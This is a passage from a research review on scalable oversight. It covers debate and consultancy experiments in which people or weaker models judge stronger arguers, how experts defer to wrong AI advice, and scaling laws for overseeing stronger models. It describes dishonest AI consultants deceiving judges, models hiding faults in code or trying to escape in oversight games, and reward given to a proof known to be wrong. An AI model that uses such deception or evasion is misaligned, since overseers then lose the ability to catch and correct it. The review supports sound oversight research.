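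People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching this wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers where the two matched. They found that people's confidence in these answers was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

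People's own answers did not improve, however. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right, although it would help a supervisor decide what to send to an expert. The method also relies on the model reporting its doubts honestly. If people prefer confident answers, training on their approval will tend to reward the model for claiming to be sure, whether or not it is.

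### Judging one's own score

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examined how well people judge their own performance when they use AI. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5.

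The second study included a group without AI and offered a bonus for accurate estimates. Confidence ratings in the table run from 0 (unsure) to 100 (certain).

| Group | People | Questions right, out of 20 | Estimated number right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 86 | 83 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 78 | 73 |

Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* makes a stronger claim than this table supports. People did better on the test with ChatGPT, but they overestimated their score by 3.8 questions with it and 3.9 without it. The first study seemed to show that AI increased overestimation, but its comparison group came from an older experiment. Discrimination was similarly poor in both groups, with an AUC of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it.

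The first study also suggests why people with ChatGPT were overconfident. They estimated that the AI alone would get 17.7 questions right and that they would get 11.6 without it. They correctly judged it the stronger reasoner but overrated it, since it averaged about 13.7 on its own. People using it scored slightly lower than that, so on average their checking added nothing. Most said they relied heavily on the AI, often pasting in the question and taking its answer.

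People who said they understood AI well overestimated their scores slightly more. Requarth concludes that knowledge about AI degraded people's ability to monitor themselves, but the correlations were only about 0.2 and can't show what caused what. Because people rated their own understanding of AI, someone inclined to overrate herself could easily have overrated both her understanding and her score.

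*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that using AI should make it harder for novices to know what they could do alone, because people normally get some idea of their ability from the quality of what they produce, and a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no sign of this in an experiment with 704 people. Those who had practised with AI predicted their scores on a six-question test about as well as those who had practised without it, and both groups slightly underestimated themselves. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the law-school experiments, with an AUC of 0.70 for people who had practised with AI and 0.75 for those who hadn't. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

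In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected AI to save them time on simple tasks, but it made them slower. Marcoccia and colleagues found that AI advice made people less willing to answer "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. This second problem is more serious for supervision, because checkers who won't say "I don't know" no longer identify the cases that someone else should look at.

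### Doctors and other experts

Most people in these experiments were not experts on the questions they faced. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students were better at telling true arguments from false ones when they knew something about the subject, so a specialist checking work in her own field should do better still.

Doctors gain from AI advice overall, but they don't reliably reject bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model cited sources, and the doctors judged whether each source supported the answer. The table shows what they did when the model disagreed with them.

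| Did a cited source seem to support the model's answer? | Physicians adopted correct advice | Physicians gave in to incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| No | 34% | 8% |
| Yes | 77% | 65% |

A supporting citation made physicians more likely to accept good advice, but it increased their acceptance of bad advice even more. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a physician who already found the answer convincing might have been more inclined to say that the source supported it. Still, the figures fit the New York debates, where a judge could verify that a quotation was real and then draw the wrong conclusion from it.

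*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) observed experts as they assessed an AI system's answers to scholarly questions. When the system gave full citations, only one expert in ten set out to check them. The others found incorrect citations only by chance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

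Skill may not always protect people, though. Requarth cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid, but six people are too few to conclude much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists more often agree with incorrect AI advice, and that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify.

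Two recent studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, are more encouraging. In the trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 judgments with an AI model's prediction in view. The prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and the researchers found that it had misled a pathologist into adopting it in only 12 of those. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% for mistakes that pathologists would probably not have made without the AI's advice. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more common, though the study had few of them to compare. It did seem to make them more severe.

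The 12 in 120 leaves out any pathologist who would have made the same mistake without help, so it isn't a false positive rate, and more than 10% of the wrong predictions may have gone uncorrected. Even so, the pathologists seem to have done far better than the mammogram readers. One likely reason is that the mammogram experiment was designed to build trust and then give wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases. The lung model was wrong only 2.3% of the time, and its mistakes may have been easier to see.

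*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice on medical consultations, points out that doctors may stop looking for mistakes when a model is nearly always right. The lung pathologists apparently stayed alert, but they knew they were in a trial. They also had the tissue in front of them, and the AI gave a prediction without arguing for it. The trial tested whether experts follow bad advice, but a stronger agent that could argue for its advice would be a harder test.

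Mathematical proofs come closer to that harder test, because the whole output is an argument. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), mathematicians graded university-level proofs by recent AI models. On one hard problem in discrete mathematics, some models made up papers and impossible constructions that looked plausible. The graders caught several of these, though any errors they missed wouldn't appear in their comments. One grader rejected a proof by Claude Sonnet 4.5 after finding a published result which implied that its construction couldn't exist, an outside check of the kind that the consultants' conversations lacked. The proof's recorded score was 0.75, even though the grader's comment began "The solution is wrong." A model trained on such scores would have received most of the reward for a proof that an expert knew was wrong.

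## Experiments in which people judge debates between stronger arguers

The people in the last section mostly had to find an AI's mistakes by themselves. In a debate, a second arguer with the same abilities looks for the mistakes, and the judge only has to recognise a good objection. People who judge debates have usually been right more often than people who hear from a single expert. It is less clear that debates help judges tell which of their verdicts are wrong.

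In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds to skim a long story, then showed them one or two rounds of argument for opposing answers to a question about it. The arguments didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that these judges learned as much from skimming as from the debaters, who had less reason to be truthful because they faced at most one rebuttal.

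### Judging a story from quotations

In the New York experiments, judges saw only the quotations from the story and could continue each debate for as long as they wanted. Few could guess the answers beforehand, and in 91% of debates the judge's initial confidence was within five percentage points of 50%.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with human arguers | 154 | 96 |
| Judge chose the right answer | 84% | 74% |
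| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Judges of debates did better than judges who heard from a lone expert, although they saw less of the story. Michael and colleagues think this is because a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a lone expert has to back up everything with quotations.

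Consultancy looks worse by score than by its 74% accuracy. A judge who stopped at once and stayed at 50% would have scored −1. Judges of consultancies averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for about 0.2 of that. Without the penalty, they would have scored about the same as someone who never moved from 50%, because their confident mistakes lowered their scores about as much as their correct answers raised them.

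Experts who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half of the experts were honest, judges must have accepted about 88% of right answers, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In discussions afterwards, judges said that consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than debates, because they couldn't tell whether the expert was lying or hiding something. Judges were overconfident even though they knew the expert might be deceiving them.

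Debate improved judges' calibration mainly at moderate confidence. Below 90% confidence, judges of debates were somewhat underconfident, while judges of consultancies were overconfident. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in both, and also in sessions where GPT-4 argued. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, only slightly above their overall accuracy of 84%.

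One pair of transcripts shows how an opposing debater can help a judge. Two judges were asked why a Russian spy in "The Cool War" sells guns to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for a plan of his own. The wrong answer, which sounds natural in a Cold War story, is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge who questioned a lone expert accepted the wrong answer. The other judge heard a debate, and put 70% on the wrong answer after the first round. This judge then twice asked the debater defending that answer for the whole passage about the sale, which included a line in which the spy pockets an invoice. The opposing debater had found a later line in which he leaves the invoice in a stolen car. The judge noticed that the debater defending the wrong answer hadn't contested this evidence, and finished 99% sure of the right answer. A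 lone expert defending the wrong answer would have had no reason to mention the stolen car.

The difference between 84% and 74% is barely statistically significant. Debate also had an advantage in the comparison, because Michael and colleagues added consultancies partway through the project, when the participants had plenty of practice with debates but were still learning how to question a consultant.

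### How the judges went wrong

The New York researchers read every session between people that ended in a mistake, about 25 of each kind, and labelled what went wrong. A session could have several labels. The table shows the most informative labels.

| What went wrong | Mistaken debates | Mistaken consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest arguer left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest arguer | 38% | 20% |
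| The dishonest arguer played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The honest arguer didn't respond to the other side | 21% | – |
| The judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

In a third of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped after a single round or right after changing sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had just persuaded them. Judges had an incentive to continue, since for a judge at 90% confidence, another round was worth the penalty if it raised her confidence by as little as two percentage points. Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of another round discouraged judges from continuing, and that a compulsory extra round would prevent these mistakes.

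Having judges continue past the first round might prevent fewer than a third of their errors, because a judge who missed a clear argument once might miss it again. The labels cover only the debates that judges got wrong, and judges probably also stopped after one round in many debates that they got right. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how risky it is to stop early.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges mostly made mistakes because they never saw the evidence that would have settled the question. Judges and experts discussed tactics in regular feedback sessions. Suggestions for judges included asking the expert to extend a quotation in both directions, and making their own best case for the opposing answer to see whether the expert could disprove it. But the dishonest experts also learned that it helped to seem cooperative, and that when a judge asked for evidence for the other answer,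 they could simply say that the story contained none.

A judge can't tell from this reply alone whether it is true. In a debate, the opponent will usually quote the missing passage if it exists.

The opponent has to find the passage first, and in almost half of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had overlooked something important. Michael and colleagues find this hopeful because better debaters would overlook less. They also acknowledge that better debaters would defend wrong answers better, so experiments are needed to determine the net effect.

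### More persuasive debaters

In the New York study, judges were right in 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4 and in 80% of consultancies with it. With skilled human arguers, judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. In its consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

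*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made AI debaters more persuasive and tested them on people. The debates used the same kind of story questions and verified quotations, and had a fixed length of three rounds. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Twenty-one paid judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

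In some debates, judges could question the debaters between rounds. In others, the same judges read a finished transcript. Their accuracy was the same in both formats. This counts against the explanation that Parrish got null results because her judges couldn't ask for clarification.

People judged debates less accurately when the debaters were weaker models, but weaker models were also less able to mislead people as lone consultants. So a more persuasive model seems to make debate safer and consultancy more dangerous, as supporters of debate would hope. But the evidence from human judges is limited. Khan and colleagues tested the weaker debaters on a different set of questions, which may have been harder. The two weaker models also produced very similar results, although AI judges had rated one far more persuasive than the other. AI judges' ratings may therefore be a poor guide to what persuades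 people.

These models may also have argued for wrong answers less well than they could. Their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, and when assigned a wrong answer they often conceded until the researchers adjusted their instructions. If a model could defend either side equally well, making it more persuasive might not make debates more truthful. The debates between humans in New York are a better test of skilled dishonesty, and judges chose the right answer in 84% of them.

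In Khan and colleagues' debates, too, most of the judges' mistakes involved a poor performance by the honest side. In 67% of mistakes, the honest side chose its quotations badly, often repeating an old one when the story contained a decisive new one. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence. In consultancy, 74% of mistakes involved a judge who failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, compared with 52% in New York.

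These judges were better than the ones in New York at recognizing when they might be wrong. When they read debates as finished transcripts, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. Their other answers must have been right about 77% of the time. An expert who rechecked only the less confident 35% would find about two-thirds of the mistakes, roughly twice as many as by rechecking the same number at random.

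Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident on the whole when judging debates, whereas the New York judges were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Part of the difference may be that Khan and colleagues didn't let anyone report more than 95% confidence, which ruled out the answers on which the New York judges had been most overconfident. Khan and colleagues' judges were also better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, and more accurate at every level of confidence examined.

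### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a less neutral subject than a science fiction story that nobody has read. Researchers had already checked the claims against scientific papers. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Many of the claims are hard for both groups. For example, someone who is sure that masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

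Each person judged a claim, discussed it over three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o (a debate) or one (a consultancy), and judged it again. The models had reference sources and cited them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancies.

The consultancy rows in this table combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for consultants who agreed with the judge's first answer and for those who disagreed. Both effects are large, but they nearly cancel out in the combined figure.

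| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Consultants moved judges about as far towards the wrong answer as towards the right one. Judges ended up accepting 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% in New York. Judges who had started out right changed sides about half the time when a consultant disagreed with them.

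A consultant with the right answer helped people more than a debate did. A supervisor who knew the expert was honest should therefore skip the debate, since an opponent would only give people reasons to doubt the right answer. In these experiments, debate limits how much a dishonest expert can mislead people when nobody knows which expert is honest.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was clearest among people with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics were also more accurate after debates (69.0%) than after consultancies (64.3%), but chance could explain that difference. It isn't obvious why a single consultant hurt the mainstream group and slightly helped the sceptics.

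Debate shifted both groups' confidence towards the truth by about 15 points on average, while consultancy shifted the mainstream group's confidence about 13 points away from it. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session tended to become more confident in their wrong answers, by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who reports 50% every time scores 0.25. By this standard, judges of debates learned only a little about which answers to trust, and judges of consultancies would have scored better by reporting 50% every time. Both groups were most overconfident when their stated confidence was above 80%.

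### When judges have only the arguments

Judges can check arguments against story quotations and cited papers. But in experiments that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, judges had only the arguments. They also faced a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

The topics were ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements to fit them. For example, one false general belief is that supersonic aircraft have never worked reliably. A false statement that fits it is that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave up because it wasn't viable. The true statement in that pair is that the country banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

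Each participant chose between two specific statements, then either read a debate of three short rounds or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with the false general belief.

After a debate, 19 of the 92 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 80 judges who talked to a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale after consultancy and by 10 after debate.

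The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the judges started well below chance, so they had a lot of room to improve. Getting 53 out of 92 right isn't clearly better than guessing, which would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance too. The best evidence for debate is the direction in which people changed their minds.

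Judges who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% correct, but more than half of them still chose the false statement after hearing an equally capable opponent argue against it. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side described Concorde's commercial service and the American ban in detail. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Both accounts sound confident, and a reader who doesn't already know about Concorde has no way to check either.

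Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something more general from a debate. Afterwards, they asked some judges about a different statement on the same subject, for example whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the question they had heard debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

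### How much the judges' confidence was worth

In this experiment, judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of people who judged alone with the answers that people in discussion groups gave before their discussion. Overall, 61.3% of these answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Only 27.6% of answers were given with a confidence of at least 85, and 75.0% of those were right, so a quarter of even the most confident answers were wrong.

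That isn't enough to help a supervisor much. An expert who rechecked every judgment below the threshold of 85 would recheck 72% of them and find about 82% of the mistakes. Rechecking the same number at random would find 72%. She would do much better with the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, where rechecking about a third of the answers would find two-thirds of the mistakes.

One reason for the difference is probably that the story judges had more evidence. A judge can tell whether the question is settled by checking whether either debater has produced a decisive quotation. In a survey during Khan and colleagues' project, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Judges who have to compare two unsupported accounts may go by how plausible each one sounds, and they can feel sure about that and still be wrong.

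### Two ways of making the arguers stronger

The four studies made their arguers stronger than the judges in different ways. The percentages in the table are the shares of judges who chose the right answer. Where the third column has two figures, the first is for the people who went on to hear a debate.

| Material and arguers | Source of the arguers' advantage | Before or without arguments | After debate | After consultancy |
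|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, argued by people | They had read the story | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Stories, argued by GPT-4-Turbo | It had the text | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims, argued by GPT-4o | Wider knowledge and sources to cite | 63%, 61% | 70% | 60% |
| Technology claims, argued by Claude Opus 4.5 | Wider knowledge and general ability | 41%, 51% | 58% | 49% |

In every study, judges of debates were about ten points more accurate than judges of consultancies. Their absolute accuracy varied much more than this gap did, and was highest when they could rely on exact quotations. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish from them that quotations are the reason, but Khan and colleagues expect debate to need some kind of verifiable evidence. Without it, they point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent an alternative story, and the judge could not detect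 it.

Hiding a text from the judge is a clean way to create a gap between her and the debaters, because she can't already know the answer and the researchers know exactly what she is missing. But the gap is narrow, because once the debaters quote the right passage, she can understand it as well as they do. Michael and colleagues saw little sign of the obfuscated arguments that had been a problem in earlier debates about physics, perhaps because a false claim about a short story rarely needs a long chain of reasoning.

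Carro and colleagues used a more capable model because this comes closer to the situation that worries AI developers, in which a model may be better at several things at once, including persuasion. This makes the results harder to interpret, because nobody knows which of the model's advantages mattered. Their questions also depended on facts that are easy to state, so the judges lacked knowledge more than reasoning ability. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

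None of these studies tests what happens when the judge can't follow the argument even with all the evidence, or when the debaters have practised on human judges until they found what works. The New York team acknowledges that its dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would beat most judges.

### Voting and talking it over

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Suppose three judges vote, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

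p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Taking a majority vote amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 88% of the time, their majority is right 96% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 65% of the time, and if each is right 44% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time.

When Khan and colleagues pooled the judgments on each story question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They aren't sure whether pooling mainly corrected mistakes by judges or by the honest debater.

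Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The weighted vote was the most accurate method they tried with people, but it was right in only two more groups than the simple majority vote.

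Groups in which most members began with the false general belief reached only 44.4% after the debate, even with weighted voting, while groups in which most began with the true belief reached 86.1%. A supervisor who doesn't know which kind of group she has chosen can't rely on the average of the two. If a whole population shares a misconception, adding more judges from it won't help.

In another experiment, group discussion didn't improve accuracy either. The 127 participants read debates and then discussed them in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Reading the debates raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, although the increase wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The discussions left accuracy at 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

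A mixed panel did no better in a fifth experiment, in which 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Their accuracy went from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, a difference that could be due to chance, and their confidence again rose by five points.

### AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the technology debates to eight AI models as well. In the simplest version, each model chose between the two statements, read the debate and chose again.

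| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the improvement by GPT-5.2 and the decline by Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people more reliably than it helps weaker AI models. This holds for changes in accuracy, but after the debates most of these models were still much more accurate than the people, who were right 57.6% of the time. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate, and the debaters could still persuade them to abandon a correct answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, a single consultant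 also lowered accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The three small models at the bottom of the table had a more basic weakness in that they favoured whichever side they read first. With no assigned belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect in the version of the experiment where the researchers checked.

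To make the models more like the human participants, the researchers also instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then often pushed a model further towards its assigned belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 4% to 20%. These figures may be weak evidence about real changes of mind, because the instructions told a model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief might just have been following the first instruction.

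In the experiments with several AI judges, a judge's confidence was misleading if it had started with the false belief. The chance that such a judge was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was between 0.10 and 0.37, so it was usually surer of its wrong answers. For judges that had started with the true belief, the chance was between 0.83 and 0.89. A supervisor who trusted the most confident judge would therefore have chosen well only if she already knew which judges had started with the true belief.

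Panels of AI judges mostly failed to correct this. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for copies in the majority. Using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference to any method. The only clear gain came from panels of seven that mixed different models, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave those judges different personal backgrounds, such as a religion and a political party, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds caused the gain.

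## Experiments with weaker AI models as judges of stronger ones

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from AI models for their study of technology debates. Model judges are cheaper and faster than people, so researchers often use weak models instead. They can widen the gap in ability by pairing a small judge with a much larger arguer. They can also train an arguer against the same judge for thousands of rounds to see whether the arguer becomes more truthful or only more convincing, which no study with human judges has done.

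Weaker models may come to judge stronger ones in real training, as well as standing in for human judges in experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about research at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for a person to judge quickly. They expect developers to use current models to grade the next generation during training, while people design the rules and audit the results.

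Models are imperfect substitutes for human judges because their blind spots differ from people's. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people explain an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. They paired successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same post, then asked eight models to play the original poster and say whether each reply changed their view. The best model matched the real person's response 59% of the time and the worst 54%, when guessing would give 50%. People responded more to replies that brought in something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

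Guessing what will change a stranger's mind is hard, and other people might not do it much better than the models. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with people, so a panel of different models might repeat the same misjudgments, and a researcher could mistake their agreement for evidence about people.

### Early comparisons

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reported the first broad comparison, with about five million model calls across nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. They were also clearly more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the question was about a text they couldn't see, but on the other tasks debate helped little or not at all.

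Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people normally use AI. The judge was then equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often and wrong ones much less often.

Some model judges also seem insensitive to how capable the arguer is. When Rahman and colleagues had AI models judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, GPT-4o did better with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one, but both consultants swayed the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B equally.

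### Oversight as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how a weaker model's chances of overseeing a stronger one depend on the gap in ability between them. They used four games and a range of models with general ability ratings from Chatbot Arena. For each game, they also rated each model separately as the overseer and as the opponent trying to defeat oversight.

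These are Elo ratings, like those in chess:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

O is the overseer's rating in the game, and S is the stronger model's. A 400-point lead again means winning about 91% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | How skill changed with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | Judges improved, debaters hardly changed | 51.7% |
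| Mafia | Work with other players to identify a hidden opponent | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that a model has hidden in a program | Both sides improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improved, opponents hardly changed | 9.4% |

The last column assumes that developers can use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time, and its advantage in the game shrinks by one point for each point of general ability it lacks. It would win 50% of the time against a model 400 points ahead. With an intermediate model 200 points ahead, each step would succeed 76% of the time, and both would succeed 58%.

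The chain helps in this example because the game favours the overseer. If the game favoured neither side, one step across the 400-point gap would succeed 9% of the time, and two smaller steps only 6%. The figures in the table use whichever number of steps works best. For Mafia, even the best chain would fail about six times out of seven.

Success generally declines further as the gap grows. According to the team's online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, it falls to near zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points. In the full paper, however, debate levels off at around 50%, which is about what a judge would score by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so comparing their success rates with debate's 51.7% makes debate look much better than it is.

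More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at getting judges to choose the wrong answer, as one would hope when both sides improve together. In the coding game, stronger models more often managed to hide a fault without breaking the program, but overseers were likewise no worse at finding the faults they hid.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart, and the estimates assume that the trends continue in a straight line. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four collections, and on one collection neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. Engels and colleagues also had to instruct the models to work against their overseers, and a model that had learned to do so in training might behave differently.

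### When a critic helps the judge

A judge's chances of reaching the right answer may depend on more than the size of the capability gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution and defended it. In debates, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

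The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic couldn't help just by revealing hidden evidence, as debaters do in the story experiments. For comparison, Elasky and colleagues used a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution unopposed. They scored judges on a 100-point scale called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well judges handle right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approved everything would score badly.

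The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself, among verdicts that turned out to be correct.

| Task | Arguer and judge | Problems each solved alone | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
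| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. With simpler judge instructions, the first pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the pairs that benefited, the judges' false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than reducing false negatives, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

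Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better than the judge at solving problems, since this was true in all five pairs.

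A critic can make a judge less careful, as happened with the gpt-oss judge. When it reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% of the time after debate. These figures are approximate because they come from reviews of a sample of transcripts, but the drop is large.

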